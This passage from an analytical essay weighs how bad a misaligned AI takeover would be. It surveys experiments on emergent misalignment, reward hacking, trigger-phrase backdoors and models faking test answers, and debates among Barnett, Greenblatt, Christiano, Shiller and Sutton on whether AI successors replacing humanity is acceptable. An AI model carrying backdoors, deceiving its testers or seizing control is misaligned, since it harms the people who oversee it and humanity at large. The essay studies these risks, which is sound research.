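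They also think an AI can be too risk-averse. Their example AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10, but a much more cautious one would steal the $10. A risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might be worse still, because it could try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a hellish future. They therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

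### Alignment targets that allow for failure

When choosing what to align an AI with, developers could also consider what would happen if they lost control of it. An AI trained only to follow instructions might have no other good aims once it stopped obeying. An AI also trained to care about others' welfare might use its power fairly well if the training instilled that concern but failed to make it obedient. Such a partial failure is plausible given Davidson's distinction between an AI's cooperativeness and its long-run aims.

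Choosing the richer target could be worthwhile even if it made takeover more likely, as it might, since an AI that cares about welfare might disobey more often. Once extinction is avoided, the expected loss from takeover is *r*(1 − *m*). Suppose that training for obedience alone leaves *r* at 30% and *m* at 0.1, for a loss of 0.27. If the richer target raised *m* to 0.3, the loss would be smaller as long as *r* stayed below about 38.6%.

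Finnveden is somewhat sceptical of attempts to make misaligned AIs share what humans value. Human values seem complex, and he doubts that developers could instil a significant fraction of them unless they could also make the AI safe. Such attempts could also produce near misses. If 5% of takeovers under the richer target became near misses worth −5, *m* would fall from 0.3 to 0.035, below the 0.1 for obedience alone. A simple target, such as some wish for people to get what they want, seems more promising than a detailed account of the good life.

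### Experiments on broad dispositions

All these proposals depend on whether training can change a model's general character. Emergent misalignment shows that it can, at least by accident. Betley and colleagues trained language models only to write insecure code. As Thornley and MacAskill describe the results, this could make the models act deceptively, give malicious advice and wish for the destruction of civilisation.

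Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports two follow-ups. In one, training on examples of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) produced the same kind of change. In the other, the change occurred even though the training data contained no misaligned behaviour. One possible explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, and later training makes some of them more prominent. Insecure code in the later training would then be evidence of a malicious character, and so would make that character more prominent.

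Researchers can also reduce such effects. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, changed the training prompts to ask explicitly for the unwanted behaviour, such as by telling the model to cheat on the tests of its code. The model then learned less of that behaviour, perhaps because cheating on request is weak evidence about a model's character. Both results are encouraging for backup plans, but neither study involved an AI that was hiding long-term goals from its trainers.

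*Plan B* (Stastny, 2025) describes an experiment closer to that situation. Stastny's team trained a model to say "MEOW MEOW MEOW" only when a trigger phrase was in the prompt, a kind of hidden behaviour called a backdoor. They then trained it to answer ordinary requests in lowercase, without ever showing it the trigger. In one version, where the model reasoned in writing before it answered, the backdoor survived but about half of the meows were now in lowercase, so the training had changed how the model misbehaved without stopping it.

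The main experiment used three open models: Llama-3 8B, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 32B. The team trained each model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, in which case it gave real help. They then trained it without the trigger to prefer refusals over useless help, and useless help over useful help. Each stage used about 3,000 to 5,000 examples. When the team restored the trigger, ordinary safety training had barely reduced the harmfulness of the answers, which another language model had rated at about 7.5 out of 10. The new method greatly reduced the number of highly harmful answers, though some remained.

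Greenblatt proposed a control for this experiment. The team trained models to prefer refusals, including refusals in German, over helping with harmful requests, to test whether unusual training data alone would disrupt the backdoor. It did to some extent, especially when the refusals all used a single stock phrase. With more natural refusals, Stastny's method worked better than the control. However, the method made models slightly more willing to comply with harmful requests in general, though rarely in a useful way. *Training with Honeypots* also found that researchers could train models to fail less harmfully under attack.

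Stastny's models had an artificial flaw and did not plan to preserve it. Producing useless instructions for making a bomb is also very different from lacking spite. He suggested testing the method on spite and decision theory but did not plan to do so himself.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested risk aversion more directly in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote 12 short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, then trained two Qwen and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as if the description were always in their context. The training used 960 open-ended situations and excluded the multiple-choice gambles used for testing. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and can take either an 86% chance of winning $28,000 or a 78% chance of winning $890,000. It loses its $70,000 if the gamble it takes fails. The intended choice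 is the $28,000 gamble.

The training made models substantially more risk-averse, although Gemma models learned the character much more readily than Qwen models. When the researchers changed the question format, such as by replacing numbers with words like "likely", the best Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average. Qwen models trained directly on gambles did so 46–57% of the time. For Gemma, direct training worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question that tested whether it would accept a good bet.

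All four models also came to favour immediate rewards more strongly. They agreed somewhat less with evidential decision theory, which Dhoot and colleagues think suits a risk-averse agent. The weaker agreement is slightly undesirable for someone who hopes that misaligned AIs will trade with distant civilisations. Two backup plans could therefore interfere with each other, so researchers would need to test them together.

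Some commercial models are risk-averse, but only mildly. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors (2026)* measured the risk premium, roughly the share of a gamble's expected value that a model would give up for certainty. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the premium rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 10% to 24%, and GPT 5.6 Sol's rose from zero to about 8%. By comparison, even the less cautious of Thornley and MacAskill's example AIs would have a premium of about 93% for an even chance of $20 million or nothing. Present models' risk aversion is helpful, but far below the level that would make cheap deals possible.

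Evidence on spite is thinner. *neuralFOMO (2025)* measured envy-like preferences. In one of its games, Qwen-3-30B began by cooperating, but after its opponent made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to reduce the opponent's score. This might be spite, or an attempt to discourage further aggression. In a game from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models (2025)*, a model that has given its partner 50 points learns that the partner gave nothing back, and is told it can give up 6 points to take 30 away from the partner. The game ends there, so revenge can't change how the partner plays later. But a model may still be following a norm of punishing selfish people, so a single choice doesn't show whether it values harm for its own sake.

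In late 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk was also studying whether training on constant-sum games, where one player's gain is another's loss, makes models spiteful in other settings, but it had not yet published the results. A positive result would give developers a specific kind of training to avoid, though it would not show whether the spite, or its absence, lasts in an AI powerful enough to take over.

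### Whether the same training could achieve alignment

If developers can remove spite from an AI, perhaps they can also remove its wish to take over. An audience member at Stastny's talk said the work might as well be Plan A. Stastny was sympathetic, but he also gave reasons why partial influence might be possible when full alignment isn't.

Almost any long-term goal gives a scheming AI a reason to behave well in training, so training may not determine what that goal is. A small intervention might then determine whether the AI wants only paperclips or wants paperclips and revenge. The AI also probably uses many of the same mental habits to pursue its own goals and to imitate an aligned system, which would let training affect both. Lying about every preference is risky when researchers are looking for lies, so an AI might hide only the preferences that matter most to it.

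Finnveden adds that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, may be unusually hard to instil, while spitefulness or decision theory might be easier to change. He estimates that the possibility of influencing these other traits separately makes research on AI personalities about 3 times as exciting, not 100 times. He allows for a larger factor if someone thinks corrigibility is much less likely or less desirable than the other traits. The modest estimate seems to me the right default for funders, because most of what researchers learn about shaping character would also help with alignment.

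Takeover is least likely in the worlds where training works best. Suppose that methods for shaping character work in half of all worlds, and that the chance of takeover is 10% where they work and 50% where they don't. The overall chance of takeover is 30%, but the methods work in only a sixth of the worlds where a takeover happens. A backup plan that adds 0.1 to the value of a takeover wherever the methods work therefore raises *m* by 0.017. A funder who relied on the methods' overall success rate would expect 0.05.

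### Persistence and backfire

A trait must also survive the rest of training and any changes the AI later makes to itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on preferences because agents usually try to preserve them, so they should last longer than habits. It describes two ways an AI might acquire its final goals. If early drives become lasting goals, developers have to influence those drives early and predict what they will turn into. If the final goals depend mainly on what training rewards, developers have to choose rewards that don't favour spite, and hope that the AI adopts the goals they encourage instead of only pretending to.

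*Alignment Pretraining (2026)* cites evidence that language models tend to revert to behaviour they learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A trait is therefore more likely to last if developers build it in from the start than if they add it at the end. Finnveden similarly expects large changes, such as different pretraining data, to have deeper effects than fine-tuning, which may only fix the cases that developers can test. As a last resort, developers could train several models in different ways and deploy the one with the best traits. He thinks this would always carry a large risk of failure, partly because the models might recognise the tests and fake their answers.

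Even a lasting reduction in spite could do harm, because an aligned AI known to be less spiteful might get worse deals from misaligned rivals, who would fear retaliation less. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this effect to be small, since rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is, and the problem doesn't arise if the AI is misaligned anyway. It considers work on reducing spite only moderately more likely to help than to harm. If the work had a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equally large harm, the expected gain would be a fifth of the benefit from success.

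Training a model to be risk-averse could also make it timid or unambitious, because the risk-averse characters in its training data may have those traits. Thornley and MacAskill recommend testing for this and, if necessary, adding stories about admirable risk-averse characters to the pretraining data. Stastny was very uncertain about which traits would be good in a misaligned AI. Reducing spite seems safest, because the case for it doesn't depend on a view about acausal trade or the right attitude to risk.

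### The cost to alignment work

Researchers who work on backup plans could often have worked on alignment instead. With the example distribution of outcomes, where *m* is 0.05, an alignment project that cuts takeover risk by 0.1 percentage points gains as much as a backup plan that raises *m* by 0.0033. The backup plan could do this by turning a thirtieth of the outcomes valued at −1 into outcomes valued at 0, which would lower the −1 outcomes' share of takeovers from 10% to about 9.7%. Which project is easier is a matter of judgement, and nobody has reliable estimates of how much work either would take.

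This work is neglected, which is a reason to expect that some opportunities would take few resources. MacAskill and Trammell, writing for Forethought, say that even latent interest in getting misaligned AI to produce a somewhat better future is tiny. The Center on Long-Term Risk has more reason than most to care about spite, but it gives the subject only part of its attention because it isn't confident that anyone can reduce spite in a misaligned AI. A funder could reasonably do the same, starting with experiments that also inform alignment research. Some precautions would take almost no resources away from alignment. For example, a developer that already trains AI systems against one another could stop selecting them by rank.

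## Whether valuable AI successors make the risk acceptable

Some people think that a future run by AI systems would be good enough even without backup plans to make a takeover less bad, so losing control is a much smaller danger than alignment researchers suppose. A few think that AI systems ought to replace us. The claims behind these views range from an AI civilisation having some value (*m* above 0 in the three-outcome model) to its having as much value as a human-directed one (*m* = 1) or more (*m* above 1). Preventing takeover is still well worth doing if *m* is 0.2, but it gains nothing if *m* is 1, and if *m* is above 1, alignment research makes the long-term future worse.

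### Successors that people would choose

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the strongest claim in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He argues that once people can design artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, they should arrange for humanity to die out and for its resources to go to those creatures.

He assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires. He then adds the principle that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if we can do so while giving up comparatively little ourselves, even if this changes who will exist.

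Most people already accept a similar principle about harm. They think it would be wrong to keep warming the climate for a small economic gain, even though many of the people who suffered would not otherwise have existed. Shiller sees no good reason to accept a duty not to make the future worse but reject a duty to make it better. He argues that human lives are far from the best possible and use land, energy and materials that could support better ones. So he concludes that the decent thing would be to let beings with better lives replace us.

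One objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller replies that it is probably easier to design a good mind from scratch than to repair one that evolved, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial creatures could vary much more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain. He also accepts that readers may take the conclusion as a reason to reject one of the argument's assumptions.

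Even if Shiller is right, his argument gives little reason to raise *m*. The successors he describes are ones that people design with care and choose to put in their place, so a future with them is human-directed. If such successors would be wonderful, the human-directed future is worth more than we thought, and a misaligned one is worth less by comparison. Suppose that half of human-directed futures end with chosen successors and are twice as good as the other half. The average human-directed future is then 1.5 times as good as one without successors. If a misaligned AI's future is half as good as a human-directed future without successors, its *m* is 0.33 instead of 0.5.

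The same is true of Bentham's Bulldog's more recent *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which argues that it is very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect on philosophy, but only after people have made these systems aligned and coherent and tested them well. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that creating such offspring could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. That is a reason to create them, but not to let humanity die out.

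### Sutton on inevitable succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that AI systems, or humans who have enhanced themselves with AI, will inevitably replace unenhanced humans as the most powerful beings, whatever people prefer. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he argues that no government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run. He also expects that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

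Sutton wants people to welcome this. He thinks the universe is passing from an age of replication, in which living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, to an age of design. He ranks this transition with the formation of stars, planets and life. He also thinks we can choose whether to regard AI systems as our offspring or as strangers. He had made similar appeals in talks. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he warned against holding AI agents to an inferior status. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that at another event he urged people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", though he called philosophy only a hobby of his.

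Sutton's four steps are a forecast, equally compatible with an *m* of 0.9 or −2. He accepts that succession could turn out well or badly. Patel agreed with all four steps but didn't find them comforting. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were kin. He compared building AI to raising children, since parents try to give their children good values without planning their careers.

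If Sutton is right that nobody can prevent succession, never building AI is not an option. People would still affect which successors arrive and what those successors want, so the inevitability of succession is no reason to care less about alignment. It may be a reason to care more, since humans could not correct a bad start by keeping AI out of power.

Others are trying to say which successors would be good enough. Faggella's podcast episode *Richard Sutton* belongs to a series on how people should define and create a "worthy successor". Effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, tend to treat the growth of intelligence and of the energy it can use as good in itself, regardless of who benefits. This is a poor test. A commenter under *Alignment and succession*, a critical essay on the wish for AI to replace humanity, pointed out that maximising a quantity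 such as complexity would produce random noise, while maximising order would produce a frozen universe in which nothing happens.

### Barnett's case for unaligned AI

In a 2024 EA Forum essay, Matthew Barnett made an argument that bears directly on *m*, because it concerns AI systems that people might create if alignment fails. It starts from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, whoever has it. On this view, a satisfied AI counts as much as an equally satisfied human. Alignment research changes what AI systems want but doesn't obviously change how many beings get what they want, so a total utilitarian has no immediate reason to value it.

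This would fail if unaligned AI systems felt nothing, but Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently sophisticated minds. Many people think octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both, it is probably not a rare accident. Leading theories also tend to explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a machine could copy. An AI might then feel pleasure in making paperclips, just as a person might in owning a luxury watch.

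Barnett next argues that unaligned AI systems would probably not have alien goals. Developers train them largely on human writing, so they should absorb human ideas about what is valuable, even if their preferences don't match ours exactly. Some might care about the experiences of others.

Barnett's last step is to argue that we should expect less of humans. A total utilitarian wants to fill the universe with happy beings, and few people share that aim. He cites figures showing that a typical American household spent about 3.1% of its budget on gifts and charity in 2019. Most people eat meat even if the suffering of animals troubles them, and many would rather preserve wild habitats than use the land in ways that would produce more happiness. He expects aligned AI to make the humans alive at the time extremely rich, and expects them to spend most of the money on themselves and their families.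 How many conscious AI systems they create would depend mainly on what was cheapest, much as it would in a civilisation run by unaligned AI.

Barnett concludes that for a total utilitarian the value of alignment is unclear and plausibly close to neutral. He is claiming, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI systems would do roughly as well as humans, rather than that they would do better. He supports alignment work for the sake of people alive today but is much less favourable to pausing AI development.

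One weak point is the inference from evolution to machines. A commenter described a common view in which intelligence is just the ability to achieve goals, while joy, friendship and curiosity are things humans happen to want. On this view, consciousness could have evolved many times without being part of what makes an optimiser powerful. The commenter doubted this view, but thought that if AI systems turned out to be varied and conscious, Barnett should pay more attention to their work than to their consumption, because they would probably spend much more time working than consuming, and fear and stress might be useful at work.

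Barnett also discusses unaligned AI in general. If the systems that seize power tend to have worse aims than other unaligned systems, as Davidson expects, Barnett's argument overstates *m*.

### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt, whose estimates gave the central *m* of 1/6, replied to Barnett in a comment on the essay. He thinks nearly all the value in either future would come from agents who deliberately try to create it. Like Brauner and Grosse-Holz, he expects minds built as tools to produce comparatively little value. If so, who tries to do good on a large scale, and how closely their idea of good matches ours, matter much more than whether AI workers enjoy their jobs or shoppers enjoy what they buy.

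He expects humans to do better on both counts. People will be able to reflect with advice from systems much more intelligent than they are. He thinks thoughtful humans would end up agreeing with one another, and with him, more than AI systems would, because present training methods may leave AI systems with complex and slightly distorted values. Small differences in values could matter a lot. Two agents who both set out to create good experiences might disagree so much about which are best that each would value the other's work at a hundredth of its own per unit of computation.

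Most humans don't have to be altruists either. Greenblatt thinks that even if only 10% of people, weighted by wealth, wanted to use their resources for the good of others, they could buy most of the computation cheaply from the rest, because status goods would take little computation.

Barnett wasn't persuaded that altruism deserves this much weight. He argued that selfish happiness counts as much as any other for a utilitarian, so an AI that makes itself intensely happy does as much good as one that creates another happy AI. Greenblatt replied that selfish agents have no reason to increase their numbers, and that ten billion rich humans enjoying themselves would be a very inefficient use of a universe. He added that AI systems trained by current methods may care about outcomes in the world and not about their own experiences at all. Barnett thought the small number of humans also supported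 his view, because a much larger population of poorer AI systems might contain more welfare than a small population made very rich by alignment. Greenblatt considered both amounts negligible compared with what deliberate effort could achieve.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose a misaligned AI civilisation would devote 1% of its resources to deliberately creating good lives, and each unit spent this way produces a value of 1. Each unit spent on anything else produces a smaller value, which is the same for humans and AI systems. The table gives *m* for two guesses about the share of resources humans would devote to this purpose, 50% and 3%. The second is close to present household giving.

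| Value of ordinary activity per unit | Humans devote 50% to deliberate good | Humans devote 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Barnett's conclusion follows if ordinary activity is nearly as valuable as deliberate good, however selfish humans are. It also nearly follows if ordinary activity is half as valuable as deliberate good and humans remain as selfish as they are now. With Greenblatt's assumptions, in the upper left of the table, *m* is close to zero. Nobody has measured the relative value of ordinary activity or how selfish humans will be, but Greenblatt's view of the relative value seems more plausible. Present economies spend very little on maximizing happiness, and they are unlikely to come close to the maximum by accident.

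The share of resources that humans would devote to deliberately doing good is harder to judge. Someone suggested to Barnett that in a million years people will have satisfied their selfish wants, and only moral aims will be large enough to use up the remaining resources. Barnett replied that we are already far richer than our ancestors, yet it isn't obvious that we give away a larger fraction of our income.

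Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, offered a different reason to trust humans. He imagined a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts, one of which is his own. A human civilisation and an AI civilisation each hold a random selection of them, but the human selection is certain to include his. If each holds 10,000, his values get a ten-thousandth of the human civilisation's resources. They have only a 1% chance of appearing in the AI's selection, so their expected share there is a hundred times smaller. The same reasoning works for a total utilitarian, who knows that some humans are total utilitarians but doesn't know whether any AI will be. The factor of 100 is weaker evidence for preferring humans than it seems, because the calculation leaves out the worth of futures that satisfy other values, which Barnett thinks is considerable.

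Pessimism about our descendants can also lead to a high *m*. A commenter on another essay, by Paul Christiano, valued the flourishing of a paperclip-making AI only slightly less than that of whatever humans become in a million years, since both would want things that seem ridiculous to us. Another commenter answered that modern life would horrify a cave-dweller until they learned that houses are better shelter than caves. On this view, people change how they pursue love, safety or knowledge much more than they change those aims. But minds that can redesign themselves have no precedent, so historical examples are limited evidence for either side.

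### How much risk a given value justifies

Even if we accept a positive value for *m*, we still need to know how much risk it justifies. Suppose that people have to choose between building advanced AI and never building it, and that the chance of total extinction from other causes is the same either way. Let *v* be the value of never building it, on the scale where a human-directed future with AI is worth 1. Building AI is better when

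(1 − *r*) + *rm* > *v*

For any *m* below 1, that means

*r* < (1 − *v*)/(1 − *m*)

The table shows the highest acceptable risk of takeover.

| Value of never building AI, *v* | *m* = −0.5 | *m* = 0 | *m* = 1/6 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 60% | 100% | any |
| 0.7 | 20% | 30% | 36% | 60% | any |
| 0.9 | 7% | 10% | 12% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 1% | 1.2% | 2% | 10% |

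If never building AI would preserve 90% of the value, someone who assigns zero value to takeover should accept a takeover risk of up to 10%. Raising *m* to 1/6 raises the limit to only 12%. Even an AI civilisation half as good as a human-directed one justifies a risk of no more than 20%. The base case's 30% risk is acceptable only if *m* is above two thirds. The value of AI successors therefore greatly strengthens the case for building AI only if they would be nearly as good as us.

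The value of *v* often matters more than that of *m*. Someone who expects a world without advanced AI to stagnate at half its potential should accept a 50% risk of takeover even if *m* is 0. Their reason would be the good that AI could do under human direction, not any value in a misaligned AI. An advocate of building AI who talks about valuable successors may be relying on a low *v*, so it is worth asking them for both numbers.

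A reader who can't decide between Barnett's value of 1 for *m* and Greenblatt's 1/6 could average the two. If each is equally likely to be right, the average is 0.58, and the limit on acceptable risk at *v* = 0.9 is 24%. The base case's 30% risk becomes acceptable only if the chance that Barnett is right reaches 60%.

Passing this test doesn't remove the reason to reduce the risk. At *m* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.9, building AI is at least as good as never building it, however high the risk, but a human-directed future would still be better than a takeover by 0.1. Developers who reduced the risk before building would gain that difference for each takeover they prevented. The long-term reason for alignment disappears only when *m* reaches 1.

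Greenblatt argued that, on Barnett's premise that humans and unaligned AI systems would both spend nearly everything on ordinary consumption, both futures would waste most of what was possible. He said that if he believed this, he would be very excited to campaign for people to hand most resources to an AI successor whose moral views they broadly found reasonable. Barnett's premises could therefore support choosing a successor carefully rather than being indifferent to which one arrives.

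### Christiano's good successors

Christiano, an alignment researcher, takes a position between people who would welcome any AI successor and those who would welcome none. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor's future must be worth at least 0.9. He considers what the AI would do with the other stars and galaxies, and sets aside what happens to people on Earth.

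He thinks people who expect to be happy with any successor are picturing AI systems as children, and says it would be just as accurate to compare them to the companies we create. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe maximising something like profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be good. Even if it happened to produce some conscious minds, he would expect little value from them, because nobody would be trying to make their lives go well. Greenblatt's reply to Barnett relies on the same idea.

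Christiano also argues that a conscious AI could deserve kind treatment without being fit to decide what happens to the universe. Sympathetic people may confuse the two, which could become dangerous because developers will be able to make AI systems that are very good at arousing sympathy. He imagines a company-like AI that seems more human than humans do, so that anyone who argues against giving it power looks like a moral monster. He also acknowledges the opposite danger, that people will be cruel to minds that deserve concern.

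He uses the golden rule to argue that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors. Suppose people ran a simulation of evolution until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then gave its members control of the real world. These beings would not share our exact preferences, but they would have arisen in much the same way we did. If every civilisation did this instead of running a 10% risk of extinction, each would give up its own world and gain one elsewhere, and all would be safer.

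Selfish civilisations could exploit this by accepting a new world and refusing to give up their own. Christiano would therefore test the simulated civilisation, and hand over control only if its members would do the same for others. If one civilisation in ten passed, the search would take about ten times as much effort. A commenter doubted that anyone could predict what aliens would do without simulating them in full, including any AI they built. Christiano thought this part was manageable, but he calls the whole plan intractable and "completely insane". He means it only to show that good successors are possible. Since some are, he thinks there are probably many, and that we should learn where the boundary between good and bad successors lies.

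He was very unsure how much value this could save. His guess, if forced, was that AI systems flourishing on their own terms could recover 25% of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI, but he said more thought might change the figure to 0% or to more than 90%. If everything else about an unaligned AI is worthless, these figures are also values of *m*. At *v* = 0.9, the acceptable risk of takeover would be 13% if *m* is 25%, and anywhere from 10% to 100% across his range.

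This uncertainty explains why he considered the question urgent. Unlike most moral questions, it can't wait until after people have built aligned AI. If a quarter of the AI systems that might take over would create futures worth 0.9, and the rest would create futures worth 0, then *m* is 0.225. If researchers could tell the two kinds apart, and developers built only the first, *m* would rise to 0.9. In the base case, that would be worth as much as removing almost 25 of the 28.5 percentage points of takeover risk. The example is optimistic, because nobody knows how to sort AI systems this way and a deceptive system might pass as a good one.

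Christiano still prefers aligned AI to an unaligned AI that is probably a good successor. Aligned AI would let people think for longer and hand over control later, while handing control to an unaligned AI might be permanent. When a commenter made a similar argument, Barnett objected that it favours human values for no good reason. Greenblatt noted in that exchange that keeping options open is valuable only to someone who expects people to choose reasonably well. Anyone who agrees with Barnett about how people would spend their wealth should therefore expect less benefit from delaying the handover.

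### The people alive at the time

These calculations give little weight to the roughly eight billion people alive now. Yet if every takeover killed everyone, a 12% risk would mean nearly a billion expected deaths. With *m* and *v* both at 0.9, even a takeover that was certain to happen would count as no worse than never building AI.

Barnett does count these deaths, and thinks they are the main reason human extinction from AI would be bad. But he doesn't think it would be far worse than the deaths from ageing that billions of people already face over several decades. This comparison leaves out that a child killed by an AI loses many more years than someone who dies at 85. People also care about what they leave to their children and communities, and nobody would be left to inherit it. And most of us think that killing a person is wrong even if they would have died eventually.

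Consent raises a separate problem. Shiller says his argument doesn't justify forcing extinction on anyone or stopping people from having children. He imagines each generation choosing to be smaller than the one before, with artificial companions to keep the final humans from being lonely. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. A violent takeover would violate both conditions. Someone could therefore agree with everything Shiller says about the value of artificial lives and still oppose taking a 12% or 2% risk with the lives of people who never agreed to it.

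These objections are weaker if AI systems gain power peacefully. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett thinks it more likely that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments. He broadly expects unaligned systems to join society and argue for legal rights. If they eventually gained lasting control this way, it would still be a misaligned takeover in the model, though perhaps nobody would die. Consent would still be a problem, since people might agree to each step without ever agreeing to the result. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* noted that humans could gradually lose their influence without anyone violating their property rights.

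On the other hand, people alive today could gain a great deal from AI, including longer lives, and someone who cares only about them might therefore accept a high risk. This argument doesn't depend on *m* either, since it would hold just as well if the AI that replaced us were worthless.

### The charge of speciesism

People who want humans to stay in control may be favouring their own species. Barnett makes this criticism of a view he calls human species preservationism. He says its holders would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, and let billions of people die, to make human extinction one percentage point less likely. He thinks they care more about an abstract category than about the individuals in it. Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex.

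The accusation of speciesism doesn't apply to everyone who fears an AI takeover. Christiano points out that both sides can want a universe that is eventually full of morally valuable AI, and disagree only about how to choose which AI to build. Greenblatt compares human control and AI control by what each would do with the same resources. In Patel's example, someone who would refuse to hand power to the Nazis is judging successors by their values rather than their species. If these writers are wrong about AI, their mistake is a bad forecast rather than speciesism.

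*Alignment and succession* defends partiality more openly. It rejects the view that a world with only AI systems left, and no humans or animals, could be better than ours. It also rejects the stronger forms of a separate view, that AI systems should steer the future. To explain why, it describes someone who loves a forest and is offered plastic plants with more of whatever they say they like. The person can't define everything that makes the forest good, so a replacement built to a definition will probably lose something. The essay adds that people may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving that they deserve to exist.

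Several readers thought the example was unfair. One described a forest with giant climbable trees, fruit, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes, and said they would happily see it replace many ordinary forests. The same reader also argued that anyone could invoke a right to protect one's own. The founders of AI companies could use it to ignore the essay, and an AI could use it to claim the universe.

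The first complaint is fair, since a good replacement is possible. The second is less damaging. A right to defend what one has doesn't normally include a right to take what belongs to others, as an AI that seized the Earth would do. But the right covers rather little. It may entitle people to keep their lives, their homes and a say in what happens to them. Because it protects individuals, relying on it doesn't require claiming that humans matter more than machines. It is much harder to see how it could entitle our species to every galaxy within reach, and those galaxies account for nearly all of the difference between *m* and 1.

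## Slowing AI development

Slowing AI development would give researchers more time to prevent a takeover. It would also leave the world exposed for longer to pandemics, wars and other dangers that a well-aligned AI might remove, and people would keep dying of diseases that it might cure. The value of delay depends on *m* for someone who cares about the whole long-term future. If only people alive today matter, it depends on how many of them a takeover would kill and how many would die during the delay.

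### Takeover risk and extinction risk

Suppose a delay moves three percentage points of probability from takeover to the human-directed future, but the extra years add one point to the probability of total extinction. The worlds lost to extinction would otherwise have had the usual 30% chance of takeover, so their average value would have been 0.7 + 0.3*m*. The base case then changes as follows.

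| Outcome | Without delay | With delay |
|---|---|---|
| Total extinction | 5% | 6% |
| Misaligned takeover | 28.5% | 25.2% |
| Human-directed future | 66.5% | 68.8% |

(Takeover falls by 3.3 points because extinction claims some worlds that AI would have taken over anyway.)

gain from lower takeover risk = 0.03 × (1 − *m*)

cost of added extinction risk = 0.01 × (0.7 + 0.3*m*)

The delay leaves expected value unchanged when *m* is 0.023/0.033, or about 0.70, and raises it when *m* is lower. The gain is 0.023 at *m* = 0, 0.0175 at *m* = 1/6 and 0.0065 at *m* = 0.5. At *m* = 0.9, the delay lowers expected value by about 0.007.

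The break-even value depends heavily on how much extinction risk the delay adds.

| Extinction risk added while removing 3 points of takeover risk | Break-even *m* |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.97 |
| 0.3 points | 0.90 |
| 1 point | 0.70 |
| 3 points | 0.23 |
| 6 points | −0.25 |

A short delay would probably add less than one percentage point to the risk that something other than AI ends all intelligent life. If that risk is 5% per century, a delay would have to last about 20 years to add one point, and a two-year delay would add only 0.1. Many of the dangers that a delay prolongs would also leave survivors, or other species that might rebuild.

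### The cost of waiting itself

Even a delay that added no risk would postpone whatever good a civilisation could do in space. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling the cluster of galaxies around our own loses more than ten trillion potential lives, assuming the cluster has about ten trillion stars and each could support ten billion people.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay loses only a small fraction of what a civilisation could achieve, while a catastrophe could lose all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Greenblatt (2025) gives a figure of a similar size in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, where he estimates that an AI that slowed its expansion by about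 a month would probably give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

Bostrom's comparison is based on counting a catastrophe as a total loss. If the future after a takeover would instead have a fraction *m* of its value without one, preventing takeover gains 1 − *m* as much, and the justified delay shrinks in proportion. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about 8 million years at *m* = 1/6, 5 million at *m* = 0.5 and 1 million at *m* = 0.9. A ten-year delay would cancel the benefit of that reduction if *m* were about 0.999999.

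A total utilitarian who opposes a delay of a few years therefore needs a different argument. They could claim that *m* is almost exactly 1 or above it, or that the delay would add other risks or fail to reduce the risk of takeover. The astronomical number of lives lost each second doesn't help them, because the number at stake in a takeover is so much larger. (Someone who discounts future lives by even 1% a year would disagree, but they would also give the distant future almost no weight.)

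### How long a total utilitarian would wait

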